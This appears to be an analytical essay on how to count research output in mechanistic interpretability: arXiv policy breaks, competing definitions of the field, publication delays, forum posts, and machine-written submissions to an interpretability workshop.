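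arXiv's rule that computer science surveys must be accepted by a journal or conference before they are posted distorts a yearly count of surveys on the site. Surveys that are never accepted disappear from the count, and others move to a later date. For example, a survey finished in December 2025 and accepted nine months later will be posted in September 2026, so it counts toward 2026 instead of 2025. Some surveys will go elsewhere, and Stanford already encourages its authors to post such papers in its own repository, where they get a DOI, a permanent identifier for citation. Authors could also submit a survey to an arXiv category outside computer science, such as statistics, where the rule doesn't apply. A fall in surveys from November 2025 would therefore not be good evidence of falling interest in a field.

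The rule also affects arXiv counts of all papers, by different amounts in different areas. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that reviews and position papers make up 23.3% of papers in human-computer interaction, 15.8% in artificial intelligence, 9.4% in computation and language, and 5.7% in machine learning. These shares are upper limits on the loss, because papers that pass peer review can still appear. Work on explaining AI to users probably appears more often in the first two subcategories, and work on circuits in language models in the last two. If so, the rule would lower the total for explainable AI by a larger percentage than the total for mechanistic interpretability, which could then seem to be catching up.

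Analysts can avoid the problem by ending the arXiv series in October 2025. To continue it, they would have to apply the new rule to earlier years, counting only surveys that a journal or conference accepted and dating each one by its formal publication. Removing the unaccepted surveys without redating the rest would not be enough, because authors used to post a survey before peer review and must now post it afterwards.

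Even a corrected series will have another break a year later. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit on how often anyone can submit papers to any arXiv category, starting October 1, 2026. According to the science blogger telescoper (2026), each person can submit two papers a month at first. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, so large groups may be able to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

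## Counting papers on mechanistic interpretability, circuits and sparse autoencoders

The name "mechanistic interpretability" is only six years old, and researchers already use it in several senses. A count of papers under that name can therefore rise because researchers relabel their work, as can also happen with explainable AI.

### The debut of the name in 2020

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah. It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The first article tried to explain neurons through their weights, and the series studied image-recognition networks. Most prominent machine-learning research was then about images, and interpretability usually meant saliency maps. Several studies had already cast doubt on these maps, and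 Olah later confirmed that he wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits from them.

Some of these researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and studied language models in a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread. In a 2021 report in that series, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They described it as an attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

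A database can miss the articles that introduced the field's name. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a collection of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350, gathered roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and used the language model Claude to pick out those on AI safety. The collection contained nothing from Distill, which the creator discovered when a reader asked about it.

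### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use the word:

- narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, showing how some internal values produce others;
- broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals, such as its weights or activations;
- narrow cultural: any research by the community that formed around the Circuits thread and AI safety;
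- broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Two papers show how much the choice matters. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues published *What do neural machine translation models learn about morphology?*, an early probing paper that examined what a translation model's internal states reveal about word forms. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues published a report in the Transformer Circuits thread on induction heads, the circuits that complete repeated sequences.

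The narrow technical meaning excludes the probing paper, because a probe can show that a model's activations contain some information but not that the model uses it. The narrow meaning includes the induction-head report, which Saphra and Wiegreffe use as their example of a mechanistic explanation. Both papers fit the broad technical meaning because they describe a model's internals.

Whether a paper counts under the narrow cultural meaning depends on who wrote it. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment research, and to the older community of language researchers if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL. Belinkov helped found the BlackboxNLP workshop, so the probing paper belongs to the older community. Under the broad cultural meaning, both papers count.

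| Definition or count | Probing paper, 2017 | Induction-head report, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical meaning | No | Yes |
| Broad technical meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural meaning | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Search for "mechanistic interpretability" | No, it predates the name | Only if the searched text contains the name |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | No, it appeared at ACL | No, it appeared as a web report |

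Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires an explanation to trace the complete causal path from a model's input to its output. This definition would exclude the induction-head report and most other early work on circuits, and few researchers have adopted it.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has broadened in use. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work under that name rarely mentions causality, and that many recent papers use it for any inspection of a model's internals. People also apply the term inconsistently. In a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

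Many language researchers from the older community have since adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the name's popularity with students and the grants available for research under it. A team that repeated the 2017 probing study today could reasonably call it that, and a search for the phrase would then count an old kind of research as new growth.

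### Whether the field began in 2020

Sawant and Krejčí present mechanistic interpretability as a new field that arose from the limits of earlier methods. Saliency maps, probes and attention maps do not reveal the algorithm that a network runs, though attention maps show where information may be moving. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct that algorithm. On this view, the field's growth curve should start in 2020.

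The researchers were also largely new. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that language models could threaten human survival. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has been one of their main routes into the field since 2021. Some of the results were also new. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together.

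The opposing argument is that mechanistic interpretability continued earlier research. Language researchers had been publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about grammar since 2016, using probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons. Many of the neuron studies confirmed their findings by intervening on the model. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and the ACL added its own track for interpretability in 2020. Activation patching, a central technique for testing circuits, came to neural networks through two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, although Nanda credited a 2022 paper. In 2023 Belinkov complained publicly that a new paper had ignored about five years of work on its subject.

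Barez and colleagues trace the history further back. Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn representations spread across many neurons, some of them interpretable. In the 1990s Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata (simple step-by-step machines) from recurrent neural networks. Barez and colleagues compare this work to the recent discovery of circuits in language models. They conclude that the name "mechanistic interpretability" became established as scattered research communities came together under it.

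The two arguments are partly about different kinds of network. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new in research on images, but they think its goals and methods directly continue earlier work in research on language. The continuity argument is stronger for language models because it rests on dated papers that anyone can check. Even Sawant and Krejčí's review accepts work from 2018 onward. However, the two accounts that support continuity are not independent, since Saphra also co-wrote Barez and colleagues' survey, and she and Wiegreffe were both publishing on these questions by 2019. The case for a new field is stronger as a claim about the people involved.

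If the field is new, its paper count starts near zero in 2020 and takes off in 2024 or 2025, as the conference counts of 13, 27 and 100 papers suggest. If it continues older work, the count starts in 2016 at the latest and probably first rose between 2018 and 2020, when the workshop and the ACL track began. The increase in 2024 and 2025 would then be a second, larger rise from a higher base. Measuring the first rise would require reading language-research papers from 2016 onward and classifying them by content, because neither the field's name nor the ACL track existed at first.

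### The classification of 55,794 conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports a count that does not depend on a single name. The team collected the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes on the basis of its title and abstract:

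- AI safety, with a focus on the most advanced models and on misaligned ones;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The model then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all the papers. Next were alignment training, with 457, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail), with 298.

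The figure of 657 leaves out general explainable AI, which belongs to a different class. A paper that explains a hospital classifier's decisions to doctors should be in the reliability class, while one that looks for signs of deception in a language model's activations should be in the safety class. A study of circuits that never mentions safety could be in either class, or under general capabilities. The 657 papers are therefore not a count of mechanistic interpretability, because they exclude research on model internals that has no stated link to safety and may include safety research that interprets models in other ways.

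The team acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. It has published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but the post gives no error rate. The model used only titles and abstracts, so one sentence about safety could change a paper's class. If authors became more likely to add such a sentence, some of the growth in the safety class would come from changes in how they described their work.

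| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team shows the yearly figures for each topic only on a chart, but its other numbers imply that at least 495 of the 657 interpretability papers (75%) date from 2024 or later. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in 2020–2022, so at most 52 of the 105 safety papers from those years were on interpretability. Interpretability became the larger topic in 2023. Even if every safety paper from 2019 and 2023 was on interpretability, that adds only 110. Interpretability therefore averaged at least 165 papers a year from 2024 onwards, compared with at most 32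 a year from 2019 to 2023.

If interpretability made up the same 28% of safety papers every year, it had about 29 papers in 2023, 104 in 2024, 210 in 2025 and 282 at ICLR and ICML in 2026. The first three figures total 343, about 2.5 times the 140 papers that Khanbayov and Kurban found under the name "mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences in the same years. The assumption is crude because the mix of topics changed, but a gap this large suggests that many papers on the subject do not list the name as a keyword.

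The classification is better evidence about the newer community than about the older one. It does not cover ACL, where many language researchers publish, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers prefer machine-learning conferences. It also starts in 2019, so it cannot show any rise between 2016 and 2018.

Most of the growth in safety papers seems to have come from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could obtain were, or 16%. These figures cover all safety topics, but if interpretability followed the same pattern, a count under the narrow cultural meaning would rise much more slowly than a count by subject.

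### The arXiv series for three methods

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts interpretability papers on arXiv by year of submission. It uses one search of titles and abstracts for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. An earlier version of the search also included the word "interpretability" alone, which matched papers from across machine learning. Removing it reduced the count severalfold.

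The author also ran a broader search for AI safety, which counts each paper once.

| Year | Interpretability search | Change | Safety search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | | | |
| 2021 | 69 | +103% | 351 | |
| 2022 | 81 | +17% | 427 | +22% |
| 2023 | 125 | +54% | 890 | +108% |
| 2024 | 257 | +106% | 2,191 | +146% |
| 2025 | 657 | +156% | 3,813 | +74% |

The 657 in the last row has no connection with the 657 conference papers, which cover eight years and different venues.

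Interpretability output grew by about 35% a year from 2021 to 2023 and by about 129% a year from 2023 to 2025, which does not fit well with the steady exponential rise the post describes. Steady growth from 34 to 657 papers would have produced about 201 in 2023 and 363 in 2024, but the actual counts were 125 and 257. By this measure growth took off in 2024, although a threshold of 50 papers would give 2021. Until 2024 interpretability also grew more slowly than AI safety as a whole, and it pulled ahead only in 2025.

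This series includes probing, an older method, so it allows a partial test of the continuity argument. It grew 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, compared with 7.7-fold for the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" at the five conferences. That is compatible with a slower but still steep rise when an older method is included. The comparison is rough because arXiv and the conferences cover different papers, and part of the arXiv growth could come from papers that use "probing" as an ordinary verb, as in "probing the limits of language models".

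### Older meanings of the method names

None of these counts gives separate yearly figures for papers on sparse autoencoders and circuits. Searching for each term would be simple, but an analyst would need to remove papers that use it in an older sense.

The name "sparse autoencoder" is difficult because the old and new uses share the same mathematics. In the version that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe, the autoencoder takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

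*f* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

where training sets the weights *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The output *x̂* is an approximation of *x*, built from *K* columns of *W*₂ and the constant *b*₂. The columns of *W*₂ act as a dictionary of features, and there are usually far more of them than there are numbers in *x*.

Barez and colleagues trace this idea to research on sparse coding and dictionary learning from 1996 to 2011. In that research, *x* was typically a piece of data such as an image patch, and a common goal was to find features that would help a classifier. In mechanistic interpretability, *x* is the activations of a trained network, and the goal is to understand that network. A search for the name alone finds both kinds of paper. Also requiring "language model" or "interpretability" would remove most of the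 older papers, along with some relevant ones on image networks.

Some precursors come much closer to the modern method. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven works on sparse encoding by language researchers, published between 2018 and 2023. A search for "sparse autoencoder" would miss any of them that used another term, such as "sparse embeddings". LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page covers the newer use, and the posts it lists include a research report from December 2022. An analyst could therefore date the method to 1996, 2018 or 2022, depending on whether they look for the mathematics, its use on language or the current research programme.

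"Circuit" is even more ambiguous, as it also refers to electronic, quantum and brain circuits. "Circuit analysis" is a standard subject in electrical engineering. Adding "language model" to the search would not fully solve the problem, because engineers now use language models to design electronic circuits.

| Search term | Other meaning | Narrower search | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sparse autoencoder" | Learning features from data for a classifier | Add "language model" or "interpretability" | Misses some work on image networks |
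| "Circuit" | Electronic, quantum and brain circuits | "Circuit discovery" or "attention head" | Misses papers that describe a circuit in other words |
| "Probing" | The ordinary verb | "Linear probe" or "probing classifier" | Misses early papers that used neither phrase |
| "Transcoder" | Software that converts video formats | Add "sparse" or "interpretability" | May miss papers that mention the method only briefly |

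In mechanistic interpretability, a transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder and learns to predict the output of one network component from that component's input, using only a few active features at a time.

Another approach is to select papers by content, as Arb Research does in its review of AI safety work in 2025, which draws only on public papers and blog posts. The review's page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 33 papers under reverse engineering, which it defines as splitting a model into circuits, describing what they compute and confirming their causal effects. This is close to the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic". The list is 5% as long as the arXiv search's 657 papers for the same year, but the two counts measure different things. The arXiv search includes probing and sparse autoencoders, while Arb Research chooses papers to show what each research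 agenda is doing and does not claim to list everything. A selection for a single year also cannot show whether work on circuits is growing.

### Output after the negative results of 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly on practical tasks and announced that it would give them lower priority. MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research in its January to March 2025 cohort of about 80 fellows, and increased the shares for evaluations and for oversight and control. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey has a section on the failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate and features that can change when the same autoencoder is trained again from a different random start.

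Total output on interpretability kept rising despite these setbacks. The arXiv count grew faster in 2025 than in any earlier year of the series. The 2025 conference papers are weaker evidence, because ICLR had collected its submissions months before the DeepMind announcement. The papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 mostly date from after the announcement, and the share of safety papers at those conferences rose again. But that share covers all 17 topics, so interpretability's portion of it could have shrunk.

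The trend for sparse autoencoders in particular is less clear. The arXiv series counts them together with probing, so growth in one method could hide a decline in the other, and it has no figure for 2026. The changes of priority also involved few people compared with the size of the literature. MATS led more safety papers than any other organisation in the conference classification, but its 48 papers were only about 2% of the total, so the curve would barely have changed even if MATS had stopped all interpretability work.

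Papers that criticise a method also add to its count. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at a time, which gave them a known set of units for testing other methods. They then scored how closely each method's features matched the known units, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Transcoders averaged 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47. Although the result is unfavourable to sparse autoencoders, a search for either "sparse autoencoder" or "mechanistic interpretability" would find the paper because its abstract contains both terms. To learn whether researchers are abandoning sparse autoencoders, an analyst would have to sort recent papers by whether they use them as a tool, test them or propose a replacement.

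## Forum posts and company web articles that the databases miss

Much of the early work on mechanistic interpretability never entered a publication database, so searches can't find it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 researchers shared most of this work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely posted it to arXiv. Some people in AI safety argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The work missing from growth curves therefore comes mainly from the years when the field began.

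### Where the work appeared

Distill, which published the Circuits thread, was the most formal of these outlets. Its guidelines describe an academic journal with its own serial number and permanent identifiers, whose articles appear in Google Scholar. An editor first judged whether a submission suited the journal, and outside experts then reviewed it. The two steps together took roughly one to four months. Reviewers worked on GitHub, and their reviews became public with the article. According to Distill (2018), readers also sent corrections and proposed edits after publication.

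Distill articles rarely had a matching arXiv paper, because the journal refused work that was substantially similar to something published elsewhere. Its editors were also wary of articles already circulating informally, since they did not want the journal to look like a blog attached to arXiv papers. Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe call Distill's Circuits thread a series of blog posts.

The editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus on July 2, 2021, which later became indefinite. Olah and three colleagues, who drafted the announcement, wrote that journal status had not changed how seriously most institutions took unconventional publications, and that they expected most authors to do better by self-publishing.

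Anthropic publishes the articles in its Transformer Circuits Thread on its own website, without a journal, and only some of them also go to arXiv. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) did, but the 2021 report that first defined mechanistic interpretability did not. The status of these articles is also unclear. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call their article *Towards Monosemanticity* a paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe list it as a blog post.

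LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are discussion sites where authors post directly and readers comment and vote. The two sites share posts, so the same text can have two web addresses. Any review before posting is informal, such as asking colleagues for comments, and authors may never turn a post into a paper.

Some of the research pages on other laboratories' websites present research directly, while others give the abstract of a paper available elsewhere. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* presents the company's own research, with a numbered reference list. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has a page that gives the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An analyst who counted every research page would therefore count some papers twice.

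### Sparse autoencoders, from forum post to conference paper

The research that brought sparse autoencoders to language models appeared in several of these outlets. It began with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a LessWrong post by researchers at an AI safety company. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. It recovered those features almost completely when it had between one and eight times as many features as the data.

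The results on a small language model looked different enough to need further experiments. The team still posted the work, describing it as preliminary and incomplete, so that others could build on it. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (Sharkey, 2023), one of the team linked to slides on a tiny language model. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* then repeated the experiment on artificial data, shared the code, and mentioned that Bricken had also replicated it at Anthropic.

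*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the first full paper, reported interpretable features inside real language models. Sharkey was one of its five authors. Bricken and colleagues published their web article a few weeks later. They credited the interim reports and the new paper, and used a sparse autoencoder similar to Sharkey's.

| Date | Record | Months after the forum report | Year in a count |
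|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Forum report | 0 | 2022 |
| April 30, 2023 | Forum update | 4 | 2023 |
| September 2023 | arXiv paper | 9 | 2023 |
| October 4, 2023 | Anthropic's web article | 10 | 2023 |
| December 2023 | Poster at a NeurIPS workshop | 12 | 2023 |
| May 2024 | ICLR conference paper | 17 | 2024 |
| No date given | Entry in the database ML Anthology | Unknown | 2024 |

LessWrong's list of posts on sparse autoencoders dates the forum report to December 2022, and both Goodfire and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite it as a 2022 work. The arXiv paper's identifier gives its month. ML Anthology lists Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) under ICLR 2024 but doesn't show when the entry was added, so the last row can give only a year.

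The first record of the method on language models therefore dates from 2022, 2023 or 2024, depending on the source. The year in which output surged varies less. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the surge to Anthropic's article and list eleven follow-up works, including one tweet, all from 2024. A forum count would show some activity in 2023, while a conference database would date some of the 2024 preprints to 2025.

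The same delays would affect a whole growth curve. If authors post papers evenly through the year and each reaches a conference eight months later, as this one did, two-thirds of them move into the next calendar year. A constant delay moves the curve to the right without changing its slope, but it lowers the count for any given year. If output doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months lowers the count by a factor of

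2^(*L*/*d*)

The arXiv series on interpretability in the previous section doubled about every 10 months from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the true count for a year is 1.9 times the recorded count if the delay is nine months, and 3.2 times if it is 17 months. If the delay shortened over time, as it probably did once researchers began posting directly to arXiv, growth also looks faster than it was.

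### Where eleven milestones first appeared

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, and their bibliography cites four of them to Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread or LessWrong.

| Milestone | Year they give | First appearance | In journals or on arXiv? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of circuits | 2020 | Distill, March 2020 | Only if Distill counts as a journal |
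| Causal mediation analysis of a language model | 2020 | arXiv, April 2020 | Yes |
| Causal abstraction analysis | 2020 | arXiv and NeurIPS, 2021 | Yes |
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 2021 | Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021 | No |
| Path patching | 2022 | arXiv, November 2022 | Yes |
| Superposition in toy models | 2022 | Transformer Circuits Thread and arXiv, September 2022 | Yes |
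| Recovery of known features with sparse autoencoders | 2022 | LessWrong, December 2022 | No |
| Causal abstraction as a framework for the field | 2023 | arXiv, January 2023 | Yes |
| Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) | 2023 | arXiv and NeurIPS, 2023 | Yes |
| Sparse probing | 2023 | arXiv and a journal, 2023 | Yes |
| Dictionary learning for circuits | 2023 | arXiv, February 2024 | Yes |

A search of journals and arXiv would miss two of the eleven, or three if it does not cover Distill. It would also date the sparse-autoencoder work nine months late, because it would find only the paper that followed the forum report. A search of conference proceedings alone would also date path patching to 2023, although it reached arXiv in November 2022.

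Two years in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's table conflict with their bibliography. They date the causal abstraction analysis to 2020 but cite the 2021 NeurIPS proceedings for it, perhaps because some of the same researchers published a related paper in 2020. They also date the dictionary-learning paper to 2023, but it appeared on arXiv in February 2024.

With those two years corrected, the three works that a search could miss all come from 2020–2022. Seven of the eleven milestones date from those years, and the other four came later. This fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account that the field moved toward arXiv and conferences after mid-2023. With so few works, though, all three would fall in the earlier group by chance about one time in five.

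The list probably understates how much ordinary work the databases miss, since authors have more reason to write up an important result formally. It also leaves out at least one influential post, published on LessWrong in 2020, in which an author writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. This method converts a model's intermediate state into next-word predictions, skipping the remaining layers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe seven later methods with "lens" in their names, the earliest from 2023. A search for papers on those seven methods would date the idea about three years late.

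### How much of the rise was a move to arXiv

If researchers moved from forums to arXiv, the number of arXiv papers would rise even if the amount of research stayed the same. The arXiv count for interpretability rose 8.1-fold from 2022 to 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the research reached arXiv in 2022 and 80% in 2025. That shift alone would raise the count 2.7-fold, and the research itself would have grown threefold.

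If the move from forums and company websites to arXiv explained the whole rise, at most 12% of the work could have been on arXiv in 2022, even if all of it was there by 2025. That could be true of the community that posted on forums, but the search also finds papers on probing, which language researchers had long published in academic venues. The count grew 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, after the move was well under way. The move probably exaggerates the rise after 2022, especially at first, but it is unlikely to have caused most of it.

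### Why posts are not papers

Adding every forum post to the count would overstate research output. Posts can be short, and authors can publish them as soon as they have something to show. Sharkey's 2023 update, which he called "very small and scrappy", was a link to slides with a brief summary. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues' web article has 24 authors and reports autoencoders with up to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion samples of a model's activations. Distill estimated that writing and illustrating one of its articles often took more than 100 hours.

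The sparse-autoencoder project has seven public records, not counting Anthropic's article: the forum report, the update, the replication, the arXiv paper, the workshop poster, the ICLR paper and EleutherAI's page. A strict count of published conference papers would include only one. Duplicates are hard for software to detect because author order can change between versions. The workshop listing names Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, whereas the ICLR proceedings put Huben first.

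Including posts always raises the total, but it exaggerates growth only if posts increase faster than papers. Suppose a topic has 10 papers and 5 posts in one year, and 40 papers and 200 posts three years later. Papers have grown fourfold, but the combined count has grown 16-fold. If researchers switch from writing posts to writing papers, the combined count grows more slowly than the number of papers.

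Existing collections of forum posts do not show how fast the number of posts on interpretability has grown. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The collection covers alignment as a whole and predates the first forum report on sparse autoencoders, so it cannot be used to date the later growth of interpretability.

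An analyst could make a newer count from LessWrong's topic pages, but people label the posts by hand, sometimes long afterwards, so a rise could reflect more careful labelling rather than more posts. The analyst would need to read a sample of posts from each year and record which ones report a new result, repeat an old one or only discuss the subject.

### Dating, citation and weighting as remedies

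One remedy is to keep the papers but date each by its first public version. This would move the ICLR paper from 2024 to September 2023, the date of its arXiv version, or earlier. It would also correct the delay for any other paper that began as a preprint.

Dating papers by their earlier forum posts requires deciding which posts and papers count as the same work. The forum report recovered known features from artificial data, while the later paper found features in real language models. Dating the paper to December 2022 would place its result before anyone had obtained it. The rule also leaves out work that never became a paper, such as the 2021 mathematical framework, and it undercounts the latest years because many recent posts have not yet had time to become papers.

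Another remedy is to add only the posts that papers cite. This would include the logit lens and Conjecture's report, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites alongside the arXiv paper and Anthropic's article. It would exclude most posts that had little influence on published research.

However, this rule undercounts recent posts, just as citation-based searches undercount recent papers. Researchers also cite posts inconsistently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit Conjecture's report to two authors and cite it to LessWrong, Goodfire names one author and the Alignment Forum, and the replication post names three authors. Software could easily treat these as different works or fail to match them. Citations also don't always point to research. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe's bibliography includes a tweet joking that it was time to "reinvent probing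 again".

A third approach counts each post as a fraction of a paper, based on its length. If a typical paper has 8,000 words, a 2,000-word post counts as 0.25, and 100 such posts count as 25 papers. This limits the effect of frequent short posts without excluding them.

But length measures the amount of writing more than the amount of research. A speculative essay can be longer than a careful replication, and many web articles put much of their content into interactive figures. Weighting by citations avoids that problem but makes the curve depend heavily on a few famous works. Citation counts also favour older posts. Counting citations only within a fixed period after each post, such as two years, would correct for this but exclude the most recent posts.

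Dating each paper by its first public version is the most useful remedy for finding the take-off date, as long as earlier versions count only when they contain the paper's main result. Cited posts can then fill in work that has no paper, with the newest years marked as incomplete. Weighting adds little, because no one has a good way to choose the weights. Plotting papers and posts as separate series is better, because readers can then see whether papers are rising as posts fall, which a combined total would hide. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their overview of methods, using colour to separate formally published work from research without peer review.

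## Whether more papers mean more research

Even a list that included every post and counted each work once would measure written output rather than research effort, meaning the time people spend on a problem. Nobody records that time, so analysts count papers instead. This works only if the average paper takes about the same effort every year.

If *A* is the number of different authors in a year, *n* the average number of papers each one appears on, and *a* the average number of authors on a paper, then the number of papers is

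*P* = *A* × *n* / *a*

Suppose 100 researchers work in teams of four, each on one paper, and produce 25 papers. If each of them works on two papers the next year, in teams of two, they produce 100. The number of papers has quadrupled, although the same 100 people are working, perhaps for the same number of hours.

Researchers can raise the paper count by splitting one project into several papers, or by giving a language model the work that a co-author used to do. If the model lets 100 people learn four times as much, the count is a fair measure of findings but a poor measure of human effort. If it only helps them write more, the count measures neither findings nor effort.

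### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, looked for signs of this in their own field. They are the workshop's programme chairs. The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML in July 2024, 320 at NeurIPS in December 2025 and 801 at ICML in July 2026. The doubling time fell from about 15 months between the first two meetings to about 5 months between the last two.

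Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 are not publications, because the workshop is non-archival (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Authors can submit unfinished work or a paper that they also plan to submit to a conference.

Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper at the same meeting rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

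The workshop chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors contained more machine-written text than average. In over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as the best, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text. Rejected papers had the most machine-written text, and heavily machine-written papers were accepted much less often than the others.

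The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review. Automatic checks flagged papers with abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily machine-written and papers with invented references. A chair then read each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or flagrantly false citations. The 59 are therefore the worst cases, not all the machine-written papers. Their high Pangram scores are partly a result of the procedure, because Pangram helped to select them.

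Acceptance may become a weaker filter. In 2026 Pangram flagged some text in half of the reviews and all of the text in 17%. Heavily machine-written papers scored an average of 3.82 in machine-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. When the same paper received both kinds of review, the machine-written reviews had scores 1.38 points higher on average, but this comparison covers only 24 papers.

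### What the detector can and cannot measure

The workshop's chairs followed a procedure that NeurIPS (2026) used for position papers. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains machine-written text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word.

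The result depends heavily on the length of the passages. At the usual length, 42.7% of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90%, but only 12.7% did with passages of about 100 words. The detector also misses more with shorter passages, since the average score of ten ChatGPT-written papers fell from 100% to 91%.

False alarms seem to be rare. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, had half or more of its text flagged. In a test on ten passages from those papers, Pangram never flagged light copy-editing or text that was at most 20% model-written. But the test was small, and all the rewriting came from one model, GPT 5.5.

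The main limitation is that Pangram judges writing style, so a handwritten paper about experiments run by an AI agent would score lower than a model-written paper about experiments that took a person six months. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't show how researchers used AI in the rest of their work. Pangram's chief executive gave them free credits for the detector. The team asked researchers for permission to publish their high-scoring abstracts, but nearly all refused, so readers cannot judge those examples for themselves.

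### Growth without the solo papers

A simple correction is to leave out the solo papers. The numbers in each group follow from the percentages, so they are approximate.

| Submissions | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 143 | 801 | 5.6× |
| One author | 13 | 192 | 15× |
| Two or more authors | 130 | 609 | 4.7× |
| From repeat first authors | 9 | 152 | 18× |

Solo papers account for about 27% of the increase. Without them, submissions grew 4.7-fold instead of 5.6-fold. Removing both solo papers and papers by repeat first authors would leave growth of about 3.8-fold, if the two groups don't overlap.

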